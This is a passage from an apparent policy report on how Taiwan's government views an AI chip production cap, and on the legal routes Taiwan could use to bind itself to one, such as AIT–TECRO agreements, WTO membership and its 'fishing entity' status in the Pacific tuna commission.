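Taiwan is a full member of APEC under the name Chinese Taipei, so it can join APEC texts on the same terms as the United States or China. In August 2025 Huang Yen-nan, then Taiwan's digital minister, led a delegation to an APEC meeting of digital and AI ministers in South Korea. At the meeting, the 21 member economies issued APEC's first joint statement on digital policy and AI, as the digital ministry reported to the legislature that October.

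A serving minister joined this statement on the government's behalf, so it carries more authority than anything Taiwanese experts said at the AI summits. Unusually, China and Taiwan both joined it, as did the United States, South Korea and Japan. Almost all the factories that make the world's AI chips are in these five economies.

The statement is much weaker evidence of the government's view of AI risk. At the meeting, Huang presented Taiwan's work on using AI to solve social and economic problems and on connecting everyone to digital services. When the ministry described the statement to legislators, it did not mention severe risks or computing power. APEC works by consensus and its commitments are voluntary, so a text that both the United States and China accept is unlikely to contain demanding commitments.

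That autumn APEC's leaders, joined by an envoy from Taiwan, adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. It promotes growth, training and investment in AI infrastructure. More infrastructure requires more AI chips, so promoting that investment conflicts with a cap on chip production.

China hosted APEC in 2026. In April of that year, Taiwan's digital ministry was planning to present Taiwan's policies at the meeting of digital and AI ministers, according to its report to the legislature. The plan doesn't show whether a Taiwanese minister attended, or whether Taiwan joined another AI text while China was chair. If Taiwan joined one, that would show that Beijing tolerates its participation in AI talks even when China is the host.

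### Statements on human rights and the internet

The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. China is not a member. Taiwan became an observer in February 2023, and the coalition later extended Taiwan's participation by two years.

In October 2025 Taiwan took part in the coalition's ministerial meeting in Tallinn, Estonia. According to its digital ministry, Taiwan co-signed three joint statements, one on AI and human rights, one on protecting human rights and preventing internet shutdowns during armed conflict, and one on digital public infrastructure. Observers such as Taiwan can evidently sign the coalition's joint statements.

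The AI statement is based on human rights, so it most naturally covers harms such as surveillance, censorship and discrimination. The right to life could also cover severe risks, but the ministry reports no commitment on frontier models or computing power.

Taiwan also endorsed the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which the United States launched with about 60 partners in April 2022. The governments promised to keep the internet open and not to use it for repression. The declaration predates ChatGPT and contains no commitments on frontier AI.

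### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US initiative, launched in December 2025, to build secure supply chains for chips and AI. It is the international arrangement closest in subject to a cap on chip production, because it deals with the hardware itself. The State Department lists 25 signatories to the Pax Silica declaration, including the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea, according to *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026), a Voice of America report reprinted by China Money Network.

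Taiwan is listed as a "Non-Signatory Participant". Instead of signing the declaration, it supported the principles in a joint statement with the United States on 27 January 2026. The two sides agreed to promote prosperity, economic security and technological progress through their economic partnership, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

Taiwan attended the initiative's second meeting, in Washington on 25 June 2026, as a non-signatory. Focus Taiwan's Japanese edition reported that the State Department stressed how important Taiwan's advanced manufacturing was to the AI revolution. According to CNA, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said at the meeting that technologies such as advanced chips and AI infrastructure had to be in the hands of trusted partners.

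Landau was talking about who gets the chips, whereas a cap would limit how many anyone makes. A government could support both Pax Silica and a cap, or it could support Pax Silica because it expects to sell more chips to its partners. Taiwan's participation shows that Taipei will align its chip policy with Washington's when Washington asks. But joining was easy for Taiwan because a supply chain of trusted partners is good for its factories, and a production limit would not be.

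### The president and the premier

President Lai Ching-te directs foreign and security policy, so his views would matter most on an international limit. In his inaugural address in May 2024, he promised to speed up Taiwan's transformation from a "silicon island" into an "AI island". His government's Ten AI Initiative aims to spread AI through the whole economy and make Taiwan a world leader in advanced computing infrastructure, according to The Washington Times (2026). A cap on chip production would make that infrastructure slower and more expensive to build.

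Premier Cho Jung-tai leads the cabinet, including the ministries that would have to carry out a cap on AI chip production. Chung reported that when Cho set up the national AI committee in May 2026, his spokeswoman said it would promote the industry's continued development while protecting social welfare and human rights. Cho also wanted the government's guidelines on AI skills to cover governance, so that people would recognise the risks of the AI they use at work.

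Cho's remarks have authority because they came with deadlines for government agencies, but they concern the use of AI in offices and schools. He did not discuss systems escaping human control, a pause in development or a limit on computing power.

### The digital minister's visit to Washington

Digital Minister Lin Yi-jing led a delegation to Washington in September 2026, where he met American officials, four think tanks and the companies OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. His ministry wrote the risk framework, which lists loss of control among AI's dangers, so the meetings were a good opportunity to raise that risk.

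The ministry's account of the visit, as 謝 reported it, describes frontier AI mainly as a tool for defending Taiwan's computers. The ministry counts about 2.6 million cyberattacks on Taiwan a day and has seen hackers start using AI to work faster. It wants closer exchanges with the United States on frontier models to help protect government agencies and critical infrastructure. With OpenAI, the delegation discussed using frontier AI to analyse threats, find software flaws and respond to incidents.

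This gives Taipei a reason to want more frontier AI. If attackers already have strong models, a defender with weaker ones is at a disadvantage, and Taiwan faces more attacks than most. A chip cap would slow both attackers and defenders, but officials responsible for stopping attacks might worry that it would slow Taiwan's defenders more.

Lin also spoke about testing how foreign AI models "understand Taiwan", including its language, history and culture. Taiwan runs such tests, which differ from those of AI safety institutes, and gives the results to the companies that make the models. Lin quoted George Orwell on controlling the past, and warned that some authoritarian states were trying to use AI to reinterpret history.

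Lin had made a related request in June, when he met two members of the US Congress, Lucy McBath and Valerie Foushee. According to the digital ministry, he hoped to work with leading American AI companies on models with a free and democratic outlook, using Taiwan's large collection of Chinese-language texts. Taiwan has reason to worry about a chatbot that describes it as a Chinese province, but a model that describes Taiwan accurately can still help someone build a weapon.

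The published account of the Washington visit does not mention loss of control, pauses or limits on computing power. This is weak evidence about what the delegation discussed and better evidence of what the ministry wanted the public in Taiwan to hear. One aim of the company meetings was to learn about AI safety, and a ministry usually leaves out anything delicate when it publicises a trip.

### Safety as a way to spread AI

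Later that month, in a speech in New York, deputy digital minister Hou Yi-hsiu made the government's clearest argument for why AI safety matters. Hou said every country faces the problems of how to spread AI widely and how to use it safely. According to 謝, Hou argued that safety makes wide use possible because people adopt only technology they trust.

Hou also called Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations a huge loss for global AI safety and for trustworthy AI supply chains, and blamed the exclusion on a misreading of Resolution 2758. This was a serving official's public request for a part in international work on AI safety, but not a negotiating position. Hou was speaking at a seminar organised by Taiwan's office in New York and a business council, and did not say what Taiwan would do or give up if it had a seat.

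*The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act* (Yu, Hsieh and Liu, 2026) makes much the same case, describing Taiwan's approach as treating safety as "a foundation for scale, not as a constraint on innovation". Yu, Hsieh and Liu are academics connected with the Taiwan AI Center of Excellence. Taiwan's representative in Singapore, Tung Chen-yuan, was one of the report's editors, so it is probably close to official thinking, but it does not bind the government.

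The argument is sound for many products. A hospital that trusts a diagnostic tool will use it more, and testing builds that trust. The argument is weaker for severe risks, where the safest choice may be to delay a model or not build it. It also leaves out constraints like a chip cap, which would deliberately limit scale.

Yu and colleagues also list the main risks of large language models that government and industry in Taiwan have identified:

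- false or invented answers
- leaks of private data
- malicious use and manipulation through prompts
- poor transparency, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible

The list is not meant to be complete. It includes malicious use, which could cover help with weapons, but it does not mention loss of control. The omission is more noticeable because, according to Yu and colleagues, the AI Basic Act's seven principles come partly from the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which asks AI developers to consider chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and models that copy themselves. Taiwan's legislators adopted general principles of this kind but left out the warnings.

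### The foreign minister and the race with China

Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung has written more directly about the competition over AI than any of his colleagues. In June 2026 he published an opinion article, *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race* (Lin, 2026), in Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the few countries that recognise Taipei. The article borrows a comparison from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who describes AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Another version, *Why Taiwan Is Critical to the U.S.–China AI Competition*, appeared in Saint Lucia, which also recognises Taipei.

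Lin argued for Taiwan's importance in the first article by writing that if any one layer is missing, "the entire system collapses". The same dependence would also make a cap on chip production effective.

In November he made the argument to American readers in the magazine Foreign Affairs. According to China Money Network, he wrote that the United States and China were competing for dominance in superintelligence, and that the result would decide whether democracies or authoritarian states set the standards of the digital era. He argued that the United States needs an advantage in every layer to win, and that it needs Taiwan to get that advantage.

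Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human abilities. The report on Lin's essay uses the word to mean AI in general, and the essay's title, *America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan*, uses "AI". So Lin was probably not taking a position on whether anyone should build AI much more capable than people.

The essay still matters because Lin is the minister who would speak for Taiwan in any talks on a cap. It was also a reply to President Donald Trump, who has repeatedly said that Taiwan "stole" America's chip industry. Lin wrote that Taiwan had lowered American technology costs and could quickly manufacture whatever Silicon Valley designed. Lin was trying to persuade Washington that Taiwan's factories are indispensable, and so had no reason to suggest that they make fewer chips.

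His argument is compatible with some caps. If the aim is to keep the United States ahead of China, a limit on American and Taiwanese production alone would defeat that aim, but a limit that also bound China could preserve the American lead, especially if it froze each side's share of output at its current level. Beijing would probably object to such a deal because it would preserve that lead.

Lin's position conflicts with the government's risk framework, in which the digital ministry warns that competition between states can lead them to deploy AI before testing it properly. The cabinet has not publicly reconciled the two, which makes it harder to infer a single national position.

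### The science council and Academia Sinica

Wu Cheng-wen, the head of the science council, came closest to addressing loss of control with his September 2026 remark about ensuring human autonomy. His office gives him the authority to speak on the subject, but he was restating a principle of the AI Basic Act and did not propose a test, pause or limit.

*Taiwan's looming AI literacy gap risks fueling misinformation* (Chuang, 2026) reports that Academia Sinica, Taiwan's highest academic institution, is preparing a policy proposal on AI. In July, Academia Sinica warned of wider social risks if people cannot judge whether information from AI is true. Its advice does not bind the government, and its warning was about misinformation. The proposal could still bring severe risks to ministers' attention, because many of Taiwan's leading scientists work at Academia Sinica.

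### Audrey Tang's signature

The strongest statement about AI risk from a member of Taiwan's government came from Audrey Tang in May 2023. Tang signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it.

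Tang was digital minister at the time, and was one of the few ministers anywhere who had publicly treated extinction as a real possibility. But people signed the statement as individuals, and it did not mention a pause or a limit on chips, so the head of a company that buys many AI chips could sign it without promising to buy fewer.

There is no sign that the cabinet adopted the statement as policy. The government that took office in May 2024 has a different president, premier and digital minister. Tang left the ministry then and later became an ambassador-at-large, a role that does not include running a ministry. Anything Tang has signed since is therefore weaker evidence of the government's position than the 2023 signature.

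Tang's influence may have helped get loss of control into the digital ministry's risk framework, but the ministry probably used the MIT list, which alone would explain the inclusion.

### Money for the industry

The digital ministry also promotes the industry whose risks it is supposed to classify. It lends Taiwanese software companies computing power from a pool of 40 AI chips, which it planned to expand to 140 in 2026, according to its April report. A ten-year programme invests NT$10 billion (roughly $300 million) in AI start-ups and related companies. The government also made private AI computing centres eligible for tax breaks meant for major public infrastructure.

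A pool of 140 chips is tiny by world standards, and the ministry could probably maintain it under almost any cap if it were willing to pay more. In Taiwan, a cap would mainly hurt the factories that make chips for export and the government's tax revenue from them.

The ministry's testing is similarly modest in scale. The ministry reported that in 2025 it was testing open models from international companies with questions from Taiwan's junior high school examination. This is a simple way to check whether a model knows the local curriculum. Yu and colleagues write that Taiwan's tests increasingly check how models respond to malicious prompts and whether they follow safety guidelines. These tests are closer to the work of an AI safety institute, and would give Taiwan more to contribute if the institutes' network admitted it.

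### Using chips to gain a say

Liu Ching-yi, one of the Taiwanese experts at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, told Focus Taiwan that Taiwan should think about using its strength in chips to win "more of a say" when countries cooperate and compete over AI.

Liu's centre works with the science council on the conditions for research grants, so she is well placed to influence officials, but she does not speak for them. She did not specify what Taiwan should ask for or how it should use a bigger say.

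Her idea could help or hurt the chances of a cap. Taiwan could offer to limit production in return for a seat at the talks, or it could use its position to demand exemptions for TSMC. Either way, it would have more bargaining power before agreeing to a cap than after, so a government that took her advice would avoid volunteering for one in advance.

### What can be inferred about a cap

Taipei's silence on a cap is slightly more informative than its missing signature at the AI summits, because ministers can give a speech without anyone's permission, but it is still weak evidence of the government's position. If the government opposed a cap, it would have no need to discuss one until somebody proposed it. If it were willing to accept a cap at Washington's request, it would still have good reasons to keep quiet, because saying so would alarm TSMC's investors and give away its bargaining position.

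If a government promotes its chip industry and never mentions a limit on production, a planner should become only slightly more confident that it would refuse one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government that would refuse a limit has a 90% chance of behaving this way, and one that would accept a limit at Washington's request has an 80% chance. Observing the behaviour then multiplies the odds of refusal by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. A planner who started at even odds would move to about 53% for refusal.

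Taiwan's public statements suggest that the United States would have to support a limit on AI chip production before Taiwan would. The foreign minister wants to help the United States win the AI race, the digital minister wants better access to American models, and Taiwan supports Pax Silica through a bilateral statement with the United States. Taiwan is therefore unlikely to propose a limit on its own, and even less likely to join one that the United States opposes. If the United States supported a limit, Taiwan would have to choose between its largest industry and its most important partner, and its public statements don't show which it would put first.

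## How Taiwan makes binding agreements without being recognised

Taiwan signs treaties with the states that recognise it, such as its economic cooperation agreements with Paraguay and Belize. It makes agreements with most other governments through representative offices, which sign in place of the two governments. Either kind can count as a treaty under Taiwanese law, so Taiwan could bind itself to a limit on AI chip production if it decided to accept one.

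### How an agreement becomes law in Taiwan

Taiwan's constitution lets the president conclude treaties and requires the legislature to approve them, but does not define a treaty. The usual definition, in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is a written agreement between states. That definition does not suit a government that most states do not recognise. For years, ministers largely decided which agreements to send to the legislature, and legislators objected.

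In the Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 329* (1993), the justices who interpret the constitution defined a treaty as a written international agreement between the Republic of China and another state or an international organisation. They held that "authorized institutions and groups" can make one for either side. An agreement between two representative offices can therefore be a treaty in Taiwanese law, whatever the other government calls it.

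Whether an agreement counts as a treaty depends more on its content than its title. It counts if it has legal effect and directly involves important national matters, such as defence or the economy, or people's rights and duties. Ministers must send the legislature any agreement that has a ratification clause. They must also send other international agreements unless a law has already authorised the content, the legislature has approved it in advance, or existing law already provides the same thing.

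A chip cap would almost certainly need the legislature's approval, because it would restrict what TSMC could do with its factories. Ministers could avoid a vote only if an existing law gave them the power.

The Conclusion of Treaties Act, in force since July 2015, put this approach into law. Legislators vote on treaties and receive lesser agreements only for the record. If they want to change a bilateral treaty, the responsible ministry has to renegotiate it with the other side. The legislature has a single chamber of 113 members, according to Peng, Chen and Yang in *National Implementation of International Economic Law*. A treaty therefore needs a majority in only one chamber, and the opposition holds that majority.

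An approved treaty has the same status as an ordinary law, but officials may need a further law to carry it out. For example, Taiwan promised duty-free entry for American cars in its 2026 trade agreement with the United States. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin said the legislature would still have to amend Taiwan's tariff law after the agreement took effect, Newtalk reported. A cap on AI chip production would probably also need both an agreement committing Taiwan to a limit and a law letting a ministry divide that limit among companies and punish violations.

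The 1993 ruling and the 2015 Act both exclude agreements between Taiwan and mainland China. The ruling therefore left unresolved the dispute that prompted it, over four agreements with a Chinese body. The lack of a clear procedure was one cause of the 2014 protests, when students occupied the legislature. If Taiwan negotiated a cap directly with China, it would have no settled procedure for approving the deal. The exclusion matters less if Taiwan and China both join a wider agreement, as they did when they entered the World Trade Organization.

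### The American channel

When the United States moved its recognition to Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act to keep dealings with the island going. Under the Act, American laws that refer to foreign countries or governments also apply to Taiwan. An agreement then goes through four steps:

1. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a private non-profit corporation that the US government funds, signs for the American side. Taiwan's office in Washington, TECRO, signs for Taiwan.
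2. Each office names a government body to carry out its obligations. For trade, these are the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) and the Office of Trade Negotiations in Taiwan's cabinet.
3. Congress reviews or votes on the agreement if it would have done so for one signed by a US government department. Taiwan applies its own treaty law.
4. The two offices notify each other in writing that they have finished, and the agreement takes effect.

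A trade agreement signed in June 2023 went through all four. Both legislatures approved it that July, and President Joe Biden signed the American law in August. USTR later certified to Congress that Taiwan had taken the measures needed to comply, and the agreement took effect on 10 December 2024. The process took 18 months for a fairly uncontroversial text about customs procedures, regulation and corruption.

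The wording avoids implying that Taiwan is a state. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade between the United States of America and Taiwan*, which AIT and TECRO signed in 2026, calls Taiwan's government "the authorities of the territory represented by TECRO". That territory is the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", Taiwan's name in the World Trade Organization. The 2023 agreement put the same name in a footnote.

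This language is clumsy, but it does not weaken the obligations. The agreement uses "shall" throughout, as an ordinary trade treaty does.

### Chips in the 2026 agreements

The two sides signed a memorandum on investment on 15 January 2026 and the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 12 February, according to International Trade Insights (2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, oversaw the second signing (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*), but AIT and TECRO are the parties.

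The January deal contains a numerical limit linked to chip production. It applies to imports exempt from tariffs under Section 232, an American law that allows import restrictions on national security grounds. A Taiwanese company building a chip factory in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying these tariffs. The multiple falls to 1.5 once the factory is finished (Diamond, 2026, *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade & Investment*). For example, a hypothetical company building a plant for 10,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 25,000 a month free of these tariffs during construction and 15,000 afterwards.

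This requires officials to measure a factory's capacity and count chips against it, and a cap on production would require much the same work. The quota does not itself cap production, since a company can make as many chips as it likes and pay the tariff on imports above the quota.

The February agreement does not mention Section 232. Its most relevant clauses are about who may receive the chips. Taiwan must introduce further rules to stop advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and "advanced computing items" from being diverted to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It must align its export controls with American ones, especially the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It must also set up administrative and criminal enforcement. Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) notes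 that this goes further than Taiwan's existing controls.

How much further depends on what "align" means, the subject of *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* (Yee, 2026). The word could mean that Taiwan must copy each new American rule, or only that it must reach similar results under its own law. If Washington limited AI chips through an export control, Taiwan would have to follow under the first reading. Taiwan exports nearly all the AI chips it makes, so a tight limit on exports would work almost like a limit on production.

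Another clause could make a cap harder, because it bars Taiwan from entering "any agreements, partnerships, or other similar arrangements" on science and technology cooperation, especially on AI, with the authorities of "countries of concern". A promise to make fewer chips probably doesn't count as science and technology cooperation. But developing inspection methods with Chinese officials might, so Taipei would be wise to get Washington's written consent first.

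### Where the 2026 agreements stand

The trade agreement was not in force in late November 2026, nine months after it was signed, and Taiwan's cabinet had not yet sent it to the legislature. According to Newtalk, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said on 26 November that the cabinet would submit the agreement and the investment memorandum together once the United States finished a tariff investigation and confirmed the 15% rate Taiwan had negotiated. The United States is due to settle the rate in early 2027.

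Congress does not appear to have voted on the agreement either. The text requires each side to complete its "internal procedures" but does not specify whether US procedures include a vote in Congress.

The delay stems from a US Supreme Court ruling. Taiwan had bargained for a lower "reciprocal" tariff, but later in February the court ruled that the reciprocal tariffs were unlawful. The Trump administration then turned to another legal basis, Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. According to *美援引301條款牽動台美關稅* (應, 2026), the administration investigated whether 16 major trading partners, including Taiwan, had "excess capacity" in manufacturing.

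In July, USTR imposed a 10% tariff on some Taiwanese goods, which Cheng said was not final (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)). In November it recommended 15%, including the ordinary tariff. Taiwanese officials say this restores what they negotiated, so the two sides do not need to sign again, according to 三立新聞網's *美國301關稅是什麼*.

The legislature's vote is hard to predict. In November, 應 reported that the ruling party was optimistic about the tariff, that the Kuomintang accused the government of putting elections before the economy, and that the Taiwan People's Party asked whether chip tariffs would rise. Neither opposition party rejected the agreement in those remarks. They also have a reason not to reject it. A scholar quoted by the Liberty Times in June warned that Washington could respond to a rejection with higher tariffs, and that Section 301 sets no upper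 limit on them.

### What happens if one side breaks the agreement

The 2026 trade agreement has no court or arbitration panel. A party that believes the other has broken a promise may "take action in accordance with its law", after consultations "when practicable". In practice, the United States would respond by raising tariffs. Either party can leave on six months' notice.

These remedies are much more effective for the United States than for Taiwan. Taiwan relies on the American market and American weapons, so a threat from Washington is likely to work. Taipei could raise its own tariffs, but this would barely affect the United States. If Taiwan accepted a cap in return for American promises, such as tariff cuts or defence support, it could do little to enforce them. The Supreme Court ruling showed that an American promise can fail even when the administration wants to keep it.

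A chip cap that held output below what existing factories could make would need to require more than six months' notice of withdrawal, because production could jump as soon as the notice expired. Six months would be less of a problem if the cap only stopped companies from building new factories, since a government that left would need years to add much capacity.

### Agreements with other governments

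Other governments use similar offices, but their agreements differ in the name used for Taiwan and in how each side can enforce them. The table compares them with the American agreements.

| Agreement | Who signs | Taiwan's name | Enforcement | Beijing's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, trade (2023 and 2026) | AIT and TECRO | Taiwan, defined by its WTO name | Each side acts under its own law | Opposes them as official dealings |
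| New Zealand, free trade (2013) | The two trade and representative offices | Separate customs territory | Arbitration between the parties | Did not block it |
| Singapore, free trade (2013) | The two trade and representative offices | Separate customs territory | Arbitration between the parties | Did not block it |
| Britain, digital trade (June 2025) | British Office Taipei and Taiwan's office in London | Taiwan | Mainly talks between officials | Opposes official agreements in principle |
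| Japan, digital trade (December 2025) | Two associations that act for the governments | Taiwan | Each association relies on its own authorities | Opposes official agreements in principle |
| World Trade Organization (2002) | Taiwan's government, as a member | Separate customs territory | Any member can sue another | Accepted it after joining first |

Taiwan's agreements with New Zealand and Singapore are the closest it has to ordinary treaties between states. Both are full free trade agreements, and an arbitration panel can rule against either side. A chip production cap with this kind of arbitration would be fairer to Taiwan than one based on the American model, because Taiwan could win a case even against a much larger partner.

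Beijing tolerated Taiwan's 2013 trade agreements with New Zealand and Singapore in large part because of their timing. Taiwan then had a Kuomintang president, Ma Ying-jeou, who was on good terms with Beijing and had signed a trade agreement with China in 2010. Both countries had already signed free trade agreements with China. No other government that recognises Beijing appears to have signed a full free trade agreement with Taiwan since. Beijing says it accepts unofficial trade with Taiwan but opposes agreements that are official or imply sovereignty. It decides case by case how strongly to protest.

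The texts with Britain and Japan are more modest. They help companies trade online and do not cover chip production. Their legal force is less clear than that of the free trade agreements. Japan's associations are formally private, and their agreements have usually committed them to seek the consent of their authorities, which does not bind those authorities directly. The Japanese government has still kept to such arrangements for decades. An agreement of this kind could work for sharing data on chip shipments, but if it set a production limit, a company that lost money could challenge its legal force.

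A partner can delay an agreement even after negotiations end. Canada finished negotiating a trade framework with Taiwan in March 2025 but had not signed it by November 2026. Taiwan's trade office blamed Canada's unfinished internal procedures, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Seeks Early Signature on Canada Trade Framework*. President Lai had called for progress in October (Focus Taiwan's *Lai calls for progress on unsigned Taiwan-Canada trade framework* (2026)). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said at a news conference in Shenzhen, China, in November that he was "hopeful". It is not known whether concern about Beijing is part of the delay.

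These offices also handle more sensitive subjects than trade. The Taipei Times reported that Taiwan signed an agreement on judicial assistance in criminal matters with the United States in 2002, one with China in 2009 and one on civil matters with Vietnam in 2010. Governments that do not recognise Taiwan can therefore agree to help its prosecutors and courts, which would be useful if someone smuggled chips to evade a cap.

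### The World Trade Organization

Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 1 January 2002, three weeks after China. The WTO admits any customs territory that has full control over its trade policy, so members did not have to decide whether Taiwan is a state. Taiwan has the same vote and legal rights as China in the WTO, and its own officials speak for it.

Taiwan has used its right to bring cases against other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2014 it brought one against Canada over duties on steel pipe, and a panel upheld many of its complaints. In 2023 another panel ruled in its favour against India over tariffs on phones and other electronics. Other members can sue Taiwan too, although none appears to have done so. Enforcement has weakened since December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body lost the members it needs to hear cases. A government that loses can now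 block a ruling by appealing.

In 2015, China and Taiwan were among more than 50 WTO members that agreed to remove tariffs on more electronic products, including newer types of semiconductor. The agreement needed the consent only of the members that chose to join. This is good evidence that Beijing can accept a technology agreement that includes Taiwan as a separate party, under the right name. But that agreement opened markets, which both sides wanted, while a cap on chip production would impose costs and raise the question of who gets the larger share.

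The WTO would be a poor place to negotiate the cap itself, because a new agreement there normally needs the consent of all members, and WTO rules restrict limits on exports.

### Which form could carry a production limit

Taiwan's commitment to a limit on AI chip production would most likely take the form of an agreement between AIT and TECRO, because the two offices have already agreed to many numerical commitments. In the 2026 agreement, Taiwan promises to facilitate purchases of $44.4 billion of American liquefied natural gas and crude oil and $15.2 billion of aircraft and engines between 2025 and 2029. Taiwan also resolves to spend more than 3% of its GDP on defence.

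An older precedent is closer to a cap on chip production. AIT's list of trade agreements with TECRO includes two from 2001 on textiles and clothing, part of a long series under which the United States set annual limits on how much cloth and clothing Taiwan could ship to it. For years Taiwan's government divided such quotas among its exporters, much as it would have to divide a chip cap among factories. But the limits applied only to the American market, so a textile company could sell its surplus elsewhere. They also protected American clothing makers, whereas a chip cap would hurt Nvidia and other American companies that rely on TSMC.

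The two sides could amend the 2026 agreement to include a chip cap, since its annexes are as binding as the main text. But an amendment must not undermine the agreement's benefits, and a chipmaker's supporters in either legislature could argue that a production limit would. A separate agreement would avoid that argument and could have its own inspections and notice period.

The main weakness of the American channel is that it binds only two parties, so it could not stop South Korea, Japan or China from increasing production while Taiwan limited its own. South Korea and Japan could each sign a matching agreement with Taiwan through their own offices, ideally with the arbitration that New Zealand and Singapore accepted. China would be the hardest to include, because Beijing would probably refuse to sign anything with Taiwan that resembled an agreement between governments, and Taiwan's treaty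 law has no procedure for such an agreement with Beijing.

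## Fishing quotas that Taiwan accepts without being a treaty party

Taiwan accepts binding limits on how much tuna its ships may catch, although it has not signed the fishing treaties as a state. In the Pacific it does so as a "fishing entity", a legal category that governments devised largely with Taiwan in mind. This status puts Taiwan under the same system of limits as China, Japan, South Korea and the United States, which an agreement between AIT and TECRO alone cannot do.

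### Why fisheries bodies needed a place for Taiwan

Tuna cross whole oceans, so a catch limit fails if it leaves out a large fleet. That fleet catches the fish the others leave in the water, the stock keeps shrinking, and the fleets that obeyed the limit have less reason to continue.

Taiwan has one of the world's largest distant-water tuna fleets. Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a state party to a fishing treaty, but Beijing could not make commitments for the fleet, because Taipei licenses the ships and punishes owners who break the rules.

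Under a 1995 UN agreement, countries are to use regional bodies to manage fish stocks that migrate or straddle borders. The agreement's rules also extend to "fishing entities" whose vessels fish on the high seas, so governments could deal with Taiwan on the basis of its ships, without deciding whether it is a state. Chen (2014), in *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries*, describes the agreement as giving such entities a way to take part in the regional bodies.

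The western and central Pacific was the last major sea area with extensive tuna fishing but no regional body, according to a US Senate document published by govinfo (2005). Negotiators therefore had the chance to include Taiwan in a new treaty from the start.

### How Taiwan joined the Pacific commission

The treaty created the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission. On its website, WCPFC counts 26 members, "25 countries and one fishing entity". The fishing entity is Taiwan, under the name Chinese Taipei. It joined in two steps:

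1. On 5 September 2000, the day after negotiators adopted the convention in Honolulu, Taiwan signed a separate document, WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000). The conference invited "Chinese Taipei, as a fishing entity" to take part, and Taiwan declared that it intended to be bound once it had met its own legal requirements.
2. After the convention took effect in 2004, Taiwan delivered a written instrument in which it agreed to be bound. Under the convention's annex on fishing entities, such an instrument takes effect after 30 days.

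The conference chairman signed the 2000 document for the other side, so no government had to sign anything with Taiwan. New Zealand, which recognises Beijing, keeps the original in its treaty archives.

Taiwan agreed to be bound by "the regime established by the Convention" rather than by the convention itself. This wording avoids calling Taiwan a party to a treaty but makes little practical difference, because the annex requires a fishing entity to meet the same obligations as a state.

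The annex also gives Taiwan a part in the commission's decisions. The commission normally decides by consensus, and it must do so when it divides a total catch among its members. Taiwan can therefore block a division it considers unfair, and so can China.

If Taiwan and another member cannot settle a dispute, either can demand binding arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration. In principle, Taiwan could take China to arbitration over tuna, though no such case is known. Taiwan can leave on one year's notice, twice what its 2026 trade agreement with the United States requires.

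The annex applies only for the purposes of the convention, so Taiwan cannot cite it as a precedent for joining anything else. This restriction probably made the arrangement easier for Beijing to accept. The fishing entity category still spread when governments set up a similar body for the South Pacific, and both China and the "Chinese Taipei Fishing Entity" signed the final act of the negotiations (SPRFMO, 2023).

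### Taiwan's current limits in the Pacific

Bigeye is a large tuna popular as sashimi. Much of the catch comes from longline vessels, which trail lines many kilometres long with thousands of hooks. WCPFC's *CMM 2025-02 38* (2025) gives annual bigeye limits for six longline fleets. The table shows the 2025 limits and each fleet's share of the six limits combined.

| Fleet | Limit in 2025 (tonnes) | Share of the six limits |
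|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17,765 | 27% |
| South Korea | 15,336 | 23% |
| Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei) | 10,691 | 16% |
| China | 9,596 | 15% |
| United States | 6,554 | 10% |
| Indonesia | 5,889 | 9% |

If a fleet exceeds its quota, the commission deducts the excess from the fleet's quota for the following year. Members can also transfer part of their quotas to each other. Japan, for example, transfers 500 tonnes to China each year.

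Most of the fleets can earn a larger quota by accepting more monitoring. Each must have observers on at least 5% of its fishing. For every percentage point of extra coverage, by people or cameras, it may catch 2% more, up to 10% more in total. Taiwan's basic limit is 10,481 tonnes. In February 2025 it promised to raise its coverage from 5% to 6%, which added 210 tonnes. A fleet that breaks such a promise has to give back 110% of the increase, which for Taiwan would be 231 tonnes.

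These limits run to the end of 2026. The commission was due to discuss how to set later limits at a meeting in Vanuatu from 30 November to 5 December (Ligaiula, 2026, *WCPFC23 to decide bigeye Tuna catch limits and Fishing rules*).

WCPFC's *CMM 2024-01 03* (2024) also limits catches of Pacific bluefin, a more valuable tuna, by Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Taiwan's fisheries agency enforces its quota by limiting the number of tags each boat gets per trip. By early June 2026 the fleet had used about 62% of the quota, the Liberty Times reported, and the agency planned to reduce the number of tags again at 70%. The commission sets only Taiwan's total, and officials in Taipei decide how to divide it among the boats.

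### A lesser status in the Atlantic

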